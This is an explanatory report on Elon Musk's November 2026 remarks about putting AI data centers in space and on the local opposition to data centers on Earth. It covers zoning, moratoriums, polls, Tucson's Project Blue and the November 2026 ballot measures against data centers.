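# Musk's November 2026 remarks on data centers in space and the local backlash against data centers on Earth

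## What Musk said after the November 2026 elections

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, made two remarks about data centers in the week of the United States midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Early in the morning after election night, he posted on X, the social network he owns, "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now." On November 6, he told investors in New York that "the pitchfork level for data centers is pretty high." Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and voters in dozens of places had backed limits on data centers.

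Taken together, the remarks suggest that the computers that run AI should go into orbit because people are turning against data centers on the ground. As far as the reporting shows, Musk did not make that argument explicitly on either occasion.

### Data centers on the ground and in orbit

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that serve users elsewhere. An AI data center holds mostly specialized chips, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells or the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for itself. Companies use these chips to train AI models and then to run them. People in the industry call the capacity for both "compute", and usually measure it in electric power rather than number of chips. They do this because chips differ between makers and improve every year or two, while the power a site can draw limits what it can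 run. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and the biggest AI sites are now on that scale.

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a linked group of them, that carries AI chips, runs on solar power and sends its results to Earth. SpaceX plans a constellation of up to one million such satellites, called Starmind. Musk showed the first design, AI1, in June 2026. Grush and Arroyo (2026) reported in *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* that its solar panels span 230 feet and its average computing load is 120 to 150 kilowatts. Musk told viewers that such a satellite is essentially "a lot of solar cells, a radiator, and laser links", and easier to design than the satellites SpaceX already builds for its Starlink internet service. Matching a single one-gigawatt site on the ground would take roughly 6,700 to 8,300 satellites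 with that computing load.

Musk has a business interest in data centers both on Earth and in space. In February 2026 SpaceX absorbed xAI, his AI company, along with xAI's data centers on the ground. SpaceX has since gone public, and by its first earnings call as a public company, in August, it had spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in a single quarter, as Sataua (2026) reported. Musk also hopes to sell data centers in space.

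### The post on X

Musk published the post about data centers a little after 1 a.m. on November 4, after staying silent on X through Election Day. That timing comes from the news site 404 Media, as cited in *Musk Says "Data Centers In Space Looking Pretty Appealing Right Now"* (Tiarsmith, 2026). He then posted, "Guess my election-interfering space lasers didn't work this time." *Guess my space lasers didn't work* (Mishra, 2026), an edited report from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the two posts in that order and describes both as sarcastic.

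Musk gave no reason in his first post, which is nine words long. The words "right now" refer to election night, but many things happened that night that he could have been responding to. Reporters offered their own explanations, which did not all agree.

Mishra discussed the post in the context of the Democratic gains in Congress. So did Open Magazine's *‘My Space Lasers Didn’t Work’* (2026), which took the remark to mean that working beyond Earth had become more appealing as the balance of power in Washington shifted. Tiarsmith, writing a day later for an investing site, related the post instead to the local ballot measures, when it was known that voters had sided against data centers in 40 of 41. The summary at the top of Tiarsmith's article describes those votes as "prompting" Musk to float the idea of computing in space. They may have prompted the post, but Musk already had the idea,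 since he had shown the AI1 design five months earlier.

If Musk was thinking of the local votes, his post bears on where a company can get permission to build. If he was thinking of Congress, he was more likely worried about federal action, since Democrats have promised to investigate his businesses and his ties to President Trump. Moving data centers to orbit would offer little protection from that, because SpaceX needs federal licenses to put satellites there.

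In the companion post, Musk was plainly joking about an election he had failed to swing, which fits the contest for Congress much better than township ballots on zoning and construction. That makes the partisan reading of the first post slightly more likely too. But the two jokes may have had different subjects, even though he wrote them on the same night, and the first could also be read simply as an advertisement for his satellites.

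### What Musk had spent on the election

Musk had spent heavily on the losing side, which is part of why so many reporters took the posts as the jokes of a sore loser. Estimates of his spending in the days after the vote ranged from about $250 million to $500 million, almost entirely because they included different things.

The lowest figure comes from NBC News, which, according to Open Magazine, reported that Musk spent about $250 million supporting the Republican Party's congressional campaigns. Mishra gives the same number for Republican candidates in general, which makes it look like an overall total, though it probably wasn't meant as one.

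The figure of $474 million reached many readers through the technology site The Next Web, where Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I’ve done enough’*, summarized a count by Theodore Schleifer of The New York Times. Schleifer added up disclosed donations to federal and state political groups since January 1, 2025, using filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), filings with the Internal Revenue Service and state records. The money went to these recipients:

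| Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| America PAC, Musk's own political action committee | about $216 million |
| Senate Leadership Fund, the main group backing Senate Republicans | $168 million |
| Congressional Leadership Fund, which backs House Republicans | $30 million |
| Other Republican groups and candidates | about $44 million |
| State efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin | roughly $16 million |

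The rows other than America PAC and the state efforts total $242 million, which is close to NBC's figure. NBC may have left out the money Musk gave to his own committee, or it may have used an older total. The similarity could also be a coincidence.

Schleifer found that Musk had spent about $212 million, almost half of the $474 million, supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who lost to the Democrat James Talarico. Musk's other donations to Texas political groups brought his total in the state to about $224 million.

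The Times considered its total almost certainly too low, because it missed dark money (donations to groups that need not name their donors) and because the federal records then available stopped at October 14, almost three weeks before the vote. Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, used the same cut-off date and arrived at $445.6 million. That count is based on federal filings and includes money from United States of America Inc., a nonprofit that Musk controls, but omits gifts to groups that do not report to the FEC. The two totals differ by about $28 million, and the $16 million in state efforts would account for more than half of that.

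404 Media's "half a billion" is the least precise of the early figures. Tiarsmith repeats it without explaining how it was calculated, and it seems to be the $474 million figure rounded up.

New filings in early December covered the last weeks of the campaign and led to two more totals. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's count of donations to candidates and committees. A day later, Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed*, cited a total of about $515 million from CNBC. Both totals include the same late giving of about $41 million, but they differ in the earlier giving they include. Bloomberg's total equals the late giving plus the $445.6 million from federal filings, while CNBC's equals the late giving plus the Times's $474 million. The late giving was $37.8 million in two payments to America PAC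 and $3.1 million in in-kind contributions.

America PAC also refunded $20 million to Musk after the election. CNBC's total equals the earlier count plus the late gifts, so it doesn't seem to include the refund. Subtracting the refund leaves about $495 million. "Half a billion" was a rough description when 404 Media published it, but it has turned out to be a fair one.

Musk talked about the loss directly at a New York Times conference later in November. Digital Journal's *Musk says he feels 'pretty foolish' for failed US election spending* (2026) reported that he felt "pretty foolish" about having spent so much for so little. He added that things might have gone much worse without the money. According to Porter, he also said he would probably have spent less if he could do it again. This regret about political spending lends some support to the idea that he was thinking about politics on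 election night, but not to the idea that he was thinking about township votes on data centers.

### The talk with Ron Baron

The second remark is better documented, though the record is incomplete. On Friday, November 6, Musk spoke for an hour with Ron Baron, founder of the investment firm Baron Capital and a longtime investor in Musk's companies. Baron was on stage at the Metropolitan Opera House in Manhattan for his firm's annual conference, and Musk appeared by video link. The fullest account is *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference* (Rogers, 2026), published the same day. *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers* (Liang, 2026) dates the talk to November 7, which must be a mistake, since Rogers's article was online on the 6th.

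Musk made the pitchfork joke at the start of the conversation. It evokes angry villagers marching on a castle, meaning that a lot of people are hostile to data centers. Rogers does not report what prompted it. Baron may have asked about the local votes or SpaceX's own sites, or Musk may have raised the subject himself. Without the lines before it, the joke shows only that Musk knew about the opposition and was willing to joke about it in front of investors. Rogers connects the joke to space in an introductory sentence that presents orbit as Musk's "obvious solution" to the dispute over data centers, but the joke itself does not mention space.

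When Baron later asked about space, Musk began with evidence that the hardware works. SpaceX had launched one satellite with an Nvidia GPU and another with a Google TPU, the latter for Project Suncatcher, Google's research program on computing in orbit. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, both were "working fine in space". The two satellites are evidence that AI chips can run in space, but they provide little evidence about the cost or about running millions of chips there.

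Musk then argued for putting data centers in orbit, citing power, sunlight and the cost of launch. He said that if the world wants to add compute at something like 200 GW a year, or eventually a terawatt (1,000 GW) a year, "there just isn't enough power on the ground" to do it realistically. He also said that a satellite's panels can always face the sun, that they collect 30% more solar power with no atmosphere in the way, and that the satellite needs only a very small battery because it has no night.

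Musk said computing in space becomes "dramatically less" expensive than on the ground once it is cheap to reach orbit. He expects Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, to cut the cost of getting there by a factor of 100 or more because it will be the company's first fully reusable rocket. But when he spoke, SpaceX had not yet tried to catch the returning ship with its launch tower, a step in making it reusable. Rogers reported that a first attempt was planned for November 13.

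Musk's reported case does not mention local opposition. It does include a shortage of power, which residents can worsen by blocking power plants or transmission lines, but he has described other causes for that shortage. In an interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he complained about utilities that take a year to study a request for a grid connection, and about a backlog in gas turbines caused by the limited supply of their vanes and blades. Both problems would exist even in a county that wanted a data center.

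The two arguments also apply at very different scales. A hostile town can already stop a single site of any size, while the power limit Musk described applies to a build-out of 200 GW a year. To add that much with satellites the size of AI1, SpaceX would have to launch between 1.3 and 1.7 million of them every year, more than the entire planned constellation. Later designs would need to be far more powerful, or the constellation far larger. His strongest argument for orbit at the conference therefore concerns a distant future and, if it holds, would hold regardless of local opposition.

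According to Rogers, nobody asked Musk about the election result. Such a question would have been his most obvious chance that week to explain the post from two nights before.

Musk said SpaceX should start launching the first Starmind computers, which it designed with Nvidia, in about the third quarter of 2027, though he added, "I'm just guessing here". He said it would "start off slow", probably reach significant volume in 2028, and reach "very, very large volume" in 2029. *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (Ehsan, 2026) pointed out in August that SpaceX's filing for its share offering, made about three months earlier, had given 2028 as the earliest date. Unless SpaceX has sped up a good deal since the spring, the filing probably deserves more weight than Musk's conference remarks, because a company can face lawsuits over what it tells investors in such a filing and so has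 more reason to be careful.

Even if Musk's timeline holds, a company that lost a site to a local vote in November 2026 would have to wait until 2028 for any substantial computing capacity in orbit.

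## How local opposition blocks or delays a data center

Communities can stop a data center by ballot, but they can also use other methods, most of which attract less attention. A developer needs approvals from several bodies before a data center can operate, and opponents can pressure nearly all of them. A refusal may end the project, make it more expensive, or send it to another county.

### The approvals a project needs

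A developer usually starts with an option on the land, a right to buy it later at an agreed price, so that it loses little money if the approvals fail. It then pursues most of the approvals below at the same time. The durations are rough and vary a lot from state to state.

| Approval | Who decides | Usual time | What a refusal does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rezoning, or annexation into a city | City council or county board | Several months to a year | Rules out the site, unless another government also has authority over it |
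| Conditional-use permit | Planning commission or zoning board | A few months | Blocks that design on that plot; the developer can revise it or appeal |
| Tax breaks | State legislature, county or city | A few months, or one legislative session | Raises the cost but leaves the project legal |
| Water and sewer service | City or regional utility | Months | Forces a different cooling system or a private supply |
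| Air permit for on-site generators | State or regional air agency | A few months to more than a year | Leaves the site without backup power or its own power plant |
| Grid connection | Electric utility, sometimes with the regional grid operator | One to several years | Leaves the site waiting, or generating its own power |
| Electricity rate or supply contract | State utility commission, or the board of a public utility | Several months | Sends the utility and the developer back to negotiate |

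Residents have their best chance to block or delay a data center when the land needs rezoning, because elected officials decide that in public and will need those residents' votes later. In April 2026, for example, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed several council members who had supported a data center (Mural, 2026, *Harvard scholar*). Where the local code already allows data centers on industrial land, a developer can build "by right", without a council vote. Other codes allow data centers only with a conditional-use permit (some states call it a special-use permit), so a board must approve each project and can attach conditions.

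A project can also fail at this stage without a formal refusal. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 250-megawatt campus of six buildings that Natelli Investments planned in Wake County, North Carolina. Natelli withdrew its annexation and rezoning applications in early 2026 and blamed zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, petitioned and attended public meetings, so it's hard to say how much they contributed to the withdrawal.

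State legislators have become less generous with tax breaks. Bernard (2026) found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that about 11% of recent data center bills (54 of 473) would introduce or increase incentives, down from about 32% (98 of 308) in a count from a year earlier. Some of the newer incentives reward developers for reducing harm. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but I expect this to have little effect on a simple count.

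Refusing water service can be a more effective way to block a data center than zoning. In April 2026 the utility authority that serves Ypsilanti, Michigan, halted all new water and sewer service to data centers for a year, as Mural reports. One blocked project belongs to the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. State universities are often exempt from local zoning, so refusing water may have been the only effective option local officials had.

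Opponents have less influence over air permits and grid connections. An air agency mostly has to check whether the generators would meet legal emission limits, and a utility has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the load. Residents can delay a permit by commenting, appealing and suing, but an unpopular project that meets the rules will usually get one. The wait for a grid connection, which Musk has complained about, depends mostly on engineering and equipment.

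### Moratoriums, bans and lawsuits

The most common tool is the moratorium, a temporary halt on approvals. It is popular partly because many places had no rules for data centers when the first proposals arrived. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys these pauses across the country. According to its companion website, a few communities in Washington state paused cryptocurrency mining in 2018, almost no other pauses followed until 2023, and adoptions rose sharply in 2025 and early 2026. Most pauses last 6 to 12 months.

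Officials are supposed to use a moratorium to write permanent rules. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) lists the usual subjects: distances from homes, noise from backup generators, the placement of substations, construction traffic and who pays for grid improvements. During the pause, officials stop accepting or approving new rezoning and special-use requests, as Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* explains for North Carolina. A project that already has its permits can therefore often continue. A developer without permits may be able to wait a year, but doesn't know what rules will follow or whether officials will extend the pause.

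Deseret News (2026) cites a tracker that listed 69 local moratoriums in force in April 2026 but only four permanent bans.

Some restrictions apply only to data centers above a certain size, measured in megawatts. On June 4, 2026, both houses of New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centers that would draw more than 20 megawatts, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. That limit exempts a hospital's or a bank's server rooms but covers practically every AI campus. The Wake County campus would have drawn more than twelve times the limit. By August, New York had become the first state with a statewide moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Maine had come close with a bill that used the same threshold and would have run until November 2027, but it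 was vetoed, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

Under a referendum requirement, officials must get voters' consent for a project or a zoning change. The requirement doesn't forbid anything, and it normally has no end date. A developer has to win a local campaign in addition to getting every other approval. Mural found that by June 2026, towns in Ohio, Wisconsin, Maryland, Nevada and California had put various data center questions on their ballots.

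Both residents and developers sue over data centers. Residents usually argue that officials skipped a step, such as giving proper notice of a hearing, and a win often only delays the project while officials repeat that step. Developers sue to overturn a refusal, as they have in Chatham County, North Carolina, and in Saline Township, Michigan, where a $16 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI is now being built despite the opposition of many residents. A small township may well decide that it can't afford to defend its decision against a developer with that much at stake.

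States can also overrule local governments. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that reduced local control over data centers, although New Hampshire legislators defeated a similar bill in May 2026. Fitzgerald, a reporter for the news service Stateline, reports that officials in Hood County, Texas, voted down a proposed moratorium after a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action.

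### The complaints about bills and water

Residents mainly complain about electricity bills, water, noise, air pollution and the small number of permanent jobs. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* includes results from an April 2026 web survey in which Gallup asked people an open-ended question about their reasons. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic harm, including higher utility bills. Another 16% named pollution, which in Gallup's categories includes noise.

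The forecasts support the complaint about bills, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Rogelberg cites studies forecasting that data center growth will raise wholesale electricity costs, which utilities pay for power, by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover wires, maintenance and other costs that do not rise with the wholesale price. If wholesale power makes up about half of a bill, the forecasts imply an increase of 3% to 15%, which for a poor household ranges from barely noticeable to painful.

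Data centers can also raise bills by requiring new power lines and substations. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident of Wake County, complained that this cost falls on "the consumers of the utility" rather than on the developer. That is often true by default, because utilities tend to spread such spending over all their customers. A utility commission can prevent this by putting very large users in their own rate class. But if the grid has spare capacity, a big, steady customer can lower everyone's bills by paying a share of the fixed costs.

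The industry has responded by promising to cover its own power and grid costs. Several of the largest technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, signed a "ratepayer protection pledge" at the White House, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* If the companies keep the pledge, it would largely address McAvoy's complaint, but it would do less about wholesale prices. When power is scarce, a company that pays the full market price still raises that price for everyone else, unless it also adds enough new generation to cover its demand.

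A data center's water use depends mainly on how it is cooled. Evaporative cooling consumes water continuously, while air cooling with a sealed loop needs little water but generally more electricity. Project Blue, a large campus under construction outside Tucson, Arizona, uses air cooling with a sealed loop. Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, reports that the owner of its wells has state permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year, or about 31 million gallons. As a rule of thumb, an acre-foot supplies two to four households for a year, so this amount would supply roughly 200 to 400 homes.

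That is a modest amount for a project of several billion dollars, even in a desert. The figure excludes the water that power plants use to make the site's electricity, and one campus doesn't represent the whole industry. Still, it suggests that the complaint about water is strong against evaporative cooling in dry places and fairly weak against air-cooled sites. But a developer who agrees to use less water will probably need more power, which strengthens the complaint about electricity bills.

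Researchers have studied the other complaints less. Rogelberg mentions a projection that the environmental and health costs of AI's growth could reach $25 billion a year nationally, but a town can't learn much about a nearby site from a national figure. Both sides have a point about jobs, since building a large data center takes many workers for a few years and running it takes far fewer. Among people who favor a local data center, 55% told Gallup they expected more jobs, and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

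Tax revenue may be the industry's better argument, since a campus full of expensive equipment can add a lot to a small county's tax base. How much of that revenue the county keeps depends on the tax breaks it offered to attract the project.

### What polls found before the election

In the national polls, most people who have an opinion oppose a data center near them, but the size of that group varies. Gallup surveyed Americans on March 2–18, 2026, and found that 71% opposed building data centers for artificial intelligence in their local area, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. Barely a quarter were in favor. Gallup modeled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has never risen above 63%.

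The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found much less opposition at about the same time, with 49% against in February and March. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that by the summer, 61% would oppose the construction of new data centers in their area and only 14% would support it, down from 21%. The summer survey covered 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

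I think the two polls' spring results differ largely because the polls offered different choices. Annenberg's respondents could say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a quarter did so in the summer. Among Annenberg's respondents who took a side, 70% were opposed in the spring, close to Gallup's result, and 81% were opposed by the summer. Gallup also specified that the data centers were for AI, which may have increased opposition.

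Attitudes to AI probably don't explain the rise, though. Over the same months, Annenberg found no significant change in how people expected AI to affect the country. Heavy users of AI were more optimistic about the technology than people who never used it, but about as likely to oppose a data center nearby (60% compared with 64%).

The opposition also crosses party lines. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed local construction. A developer therefore can't easily avoid opposition by moving to a conservative county, although Gallup found strong opposition more common among Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%).

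Gallup's results also suggest that paying for its own power would gain the industry less support than it might hope. People who worried about the availability and cost of energy were only slightly more likely to oppose a local data center than people who did not (73% versus 65%). The gap was much wider between people who worried about the environment and those who did not (78% versus 52%).

### How many projects opposition has stopped

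By August 2026 more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, according to McGuireWoods, and legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. These counts are a better measure of political feeling than of lost computing capacity. Mansfield, Massachusetts, for example, passed a ban although no developer had shown interest in the town, according to the property news site Bisnow.

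Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the best available tally of affected projects, found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June. The two quarters total about 120 projects worth nearly $200 billion, unless some projects appear in both. Mural puts the number of pending proposals nationwide at over 1,000, so opposition may have affected about one in eight or nine of them.

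Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, sells the project-level data behind its totals. Its free summary doesn't explain how it decides that opposition, rather than a lack of power or money, caused a delay. It also combines blocked projects with delayed ones, although a six-month delay is much less serious for a developer than losing a site and having to start again. McGuireWoods gives a much lower total of $64 billion for blocked or delayed projects, less than Data Center Watch counted in either quarter, but this figure is probably older.

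Local opposition is one of several causes of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a February report in which the data firm Sightline Climate found that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be delayed. Up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no sign of construction, even though a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Axios names power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition as causes.

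The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes claims of this kind, saying they rest on forecasts that take developers' announcements at face value. Over six months, its own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented data centers by less than 5%.

These findings are compatible because developers announce far more projects than they will ever build, so opponents can defeat dozens of proposals that careful forecasts never included. Also, most capacity due at the end of 2026 is on sites that got permits before the backlash grew. If opposition is reducing the supply of computing, the effect should appear mainly in 2027 and later, and the SemiAnalysis figures cannot rule that out.

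A developer whose project is defeated may build it somewhere else. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for campaigners, argues for federal action because developers can respond to a local ban by moving to a neighboring state with weaker rules. When they do, the dollar value of blocked projects overstates how much computing capacity the industry has lost.

### Project Blue

Project Blue shows that a developer can lose the most prominent vote and still build. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, planned up to ten buildings on 290 acres north of the Pima County Fairgrounds, on the southeastern edge of Tucson. The first phase was to cost $3.6 billion and, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue Updated Fact Sheet* (2025), could have been running as soon as 2027.

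On June 17, 2025, before the city acted, the Pima County Board of Supervisors authorized zoning that permits light industry, including data centers, on the site, according to City of Tucson's *Project Blue*. It also approved an agreement for Beale to buy the land. The plan also depended on the city because Beale wanted Tucson to annex the site and supply it with reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater. Beale offered to pay for an 18-mile pipeline to carry the water, according to AZBEX's *Project Blue Developers Considering 2 Additional Tucson Area Sites*.

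In its *Project Blue Community Meeting Presentation* (August 2025), Beale Infrastructure promised to spend over $100 million on access to reclaimed water and to replace at least as much water as it consumed. It said that this project and a second one in the city would together take 6% of Tucson's reclaimed supply. But the city council refused to annex the site that month, after strong local opposition.

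After the refusal, the project could not use the city's water, but its county zoning remained in place. Beale redesigned the campus around air cooling with a closed loop, a design it said it had developed with the county supervisors, and went ahead under county rules. Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward* says that the new cooling system had apparently led Amazon to withdraw as a customer.

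Beale still needed electricity, and in early December 2025 the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, voted 4–1 to approve a power agreement with Tucson Electric Power, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Site work was under way by April 17, 2026, according to Schutte's *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10* (2026).

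Opponents continued their campaign by pressuring the builders' suppliers. Cree (2026) reported in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* that in July a recycling and green waste business in Tucson stopped providing water to the construction crews after a public backlash. Work continued despite this, and as of early December 2026 contractors had drilled the wells. Beale said the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028.

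So the project is one to two years behind its original date. Part of that delay is probably ordinary slippage, since "as soon as 2027" was optimistic. Because of the council's refusal, the campus will probably use much less water than an evaporative design would have, but its wells draw on groundwater, whereas the original plan relied on treated wastewater.

Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, lists Project Blue as canceled, which is a good reason to be wary of any tally that nobody has checked site by site. Beale has proposed a second campus in Marana, northwest of Tucson. AZBEX's *Beale Proposing 600 Acre Data Center Campus in Marana* describes a site about twice the size of the first and more than a mile from the nearest housing subdivision.

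## What voters decided about data centers on November 3, 2026

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and the industry lost all but one, according to CNBC's count, which Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, reached the same total. On the same night, Democrats who had promised to reexamine the industry's expansion won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Those three races could affect far more computing capacity than the local votes, many of which were in small cities and nine of which were nonbinding.

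### Why the counts differ

The Washington Post reported a smaller number, at least 29 jurisdictions that passed bans or restrictions (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bad Day for Elon Musk and Super Intelligence*, 2026). Most of the gap comes from the wording of the ballot questions. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have permitted or endorsed them. A count of only the restrictions that passed leaves out most of those 13. Wilmington, Ohio, and Boulder City, Nevada, refused to open land to data centers, and adding them to the 27 gives 29, though that may be a coincidence.

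Some places also voted on more than one measure. Wilmington, Ohio, voted separately on four parcels of land, so the state had 21 measures in 18 communities, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

*Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that late on election night, 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading, and roughly a dozen more communities had yet to report. The figures come from Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, which has its own rules for what to include. Fortune later gave a total of 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). That is close to the sum of the tracker's early figures, so Fortune may have used the same list. In all of these counts, the industry won only once.

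The 40-to-1 result probably exaggerates how hostile the country is, because opponents chose where most of the votes took place. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found in September that citizens' petitions had put 31 of that year's 38 known measures on the ballot. People gather signatures where a project has already angered their neighbors. But the industry also lost where officials had asked voters for permission to build. In Wilmington, city leaders put the four rezonings on the ballot, and roughly 80% of voters rejected each one.

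### What the measures do in law

The table sorts Ballotpedia's 41 measures by their legal effect.

| What voters did | Measures | Where | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | No new data centers |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | No large data centers, or none outside narrow exceptions |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine | A pause on development |
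| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Data centers only on land zoned for them |
| Required future votes | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Large projects need voters' consent |
| Required financial guarantees | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Developers seeking certain tax incentives must back up their promises |
| Refused rezonings or other permissions | 6 | Wilmington (4) and Ashville, Ohio; Boulder City, Nevada | Earlier rules stay in place |
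| Took an advisory position against data centers | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio | None |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | None |

So 25 measures created new legal restrictions, and only 17 of those were bans of any kind.

The most common measures in Ohio were local versions of a proposal by Conserve Ohio, which is campaigning to amend the state constitution to prohibit data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. The Highland County Press reports that nine communities passed local versions. Like New York's 20-megawatt threshold, this limit rules out nearly every AI campus.

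Sunbury, north of Columbus, put that limit in its city charter, although Amazon was already planning a data center there. Focal News' *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026) reported on November 14 that city officials were still working out what the vote meant for the project, while residents demanded that they honor the result. The project's fate will probably depend on which approvals Amazon held on election day.

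Conflicting reports make it unclear whether Granville, east of Columbus, banned data centers outright. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists it among five Ohio communities that approved full bans, along with Urbana, Hubbard, Upper Sandusky and Piqua. But Ballotpedia counts only three full bans in the state, and by that count at least two of the five allow some data centers. Granville may well have adopted the 25-megawatt limit instead.

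Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a village council resolution that set out terms to guide negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX. Opponents had forced a referendum on the resolution after the council passed it. The result removes the agreed basis for a deal and shows the council what residents think of one, but it does not prohibit data centers in Ashville.

The Washington Post singled out a non-binding vote in Joliet Township, Illinois, where nearly 80% of voters "moved to restrict data centers." Ballotpedia classes all seven Illinois measures as non-binding, two as statements of opposition and five as statements of support. The Joliet Township result may still worry local officials, but a developer with the right zoning can ignore it.

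In Janesville, Wisconsin, more than 60% of voters backed a measure that requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million at one site, an abandoned General Motors plant. No serious AI data center could cost less than that. Ballotpedia describes the project that prompted the measure as an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus of 11 buildings, proposed by the developer Viridian Partners. Its cost is almost 18 times the threshold. Viridian could still win a second vote, perhaps by offering the city more, but it would have to persuade an electorate that has just voted to restrict the project.

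Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A developer could use air cooling, as Beale did at Project Blue, to stay under the water limit, but not the power limit. In Perry, on Lake Erie, more than 87% of voters approved a much milder rule, which was among the most lopsided results of the night. A large data center that takes tax incentives there must put up a bond, which works something like an insurance policy on the tax revenue it has promised. A company that expects to deliver that revenue can accept this requirement.

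Upper Sandusky's ban may not cover the project it targets. In June, Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant on a 46-acre site that would sell its power to a data center on an adjacent 100-acre parcel. Angela Huffman, a farmer who heads the watchdog group Farm Action, described the site as "right outside" the city. If she meant outside the city limits, the ban would apply only if the developer needed the city to annex the land.

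The local results in Ohio, the state with the most measures, also add less than they might seem to, because councils and township boards had already passed far more restrictions there than voters did on November 3. Ohio had 125 local data center moratoriums before the election, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. The tracker that Deseret News cited in April had found only 69 in the whole country.

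### The vote in Harwood

The industry won only in Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review process for large developments by 325 votes to 105. The proposal would have required an independent review of technical information, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

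The title of Greenwood's article overstates the vote. The measure applied to other large developments too, and the mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed it as too expensive for a city of Harwood's size. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital is already developing on 320 acres the city council rezoned in September 2025. Still, voters who knew that project well voted about three to one against making the next one harder. That is mild evidence that hosting a data center doesn't always turn a town against the industry.

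In December, Clarksville, Arkansas, is due to vote on two measures on bonds for data center projects, and Mandan, North Dakota, on one that would prohibit data centers.

### The races for governor and senator

Texas has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott there after campaigning heavily on data centers. She promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passed "real protections" for Texans, as Bickerton (2026) reported in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. Her proposed conditions include skilled union labor and an end to the non-disclosure agreements that developers often ask local officials to sign.

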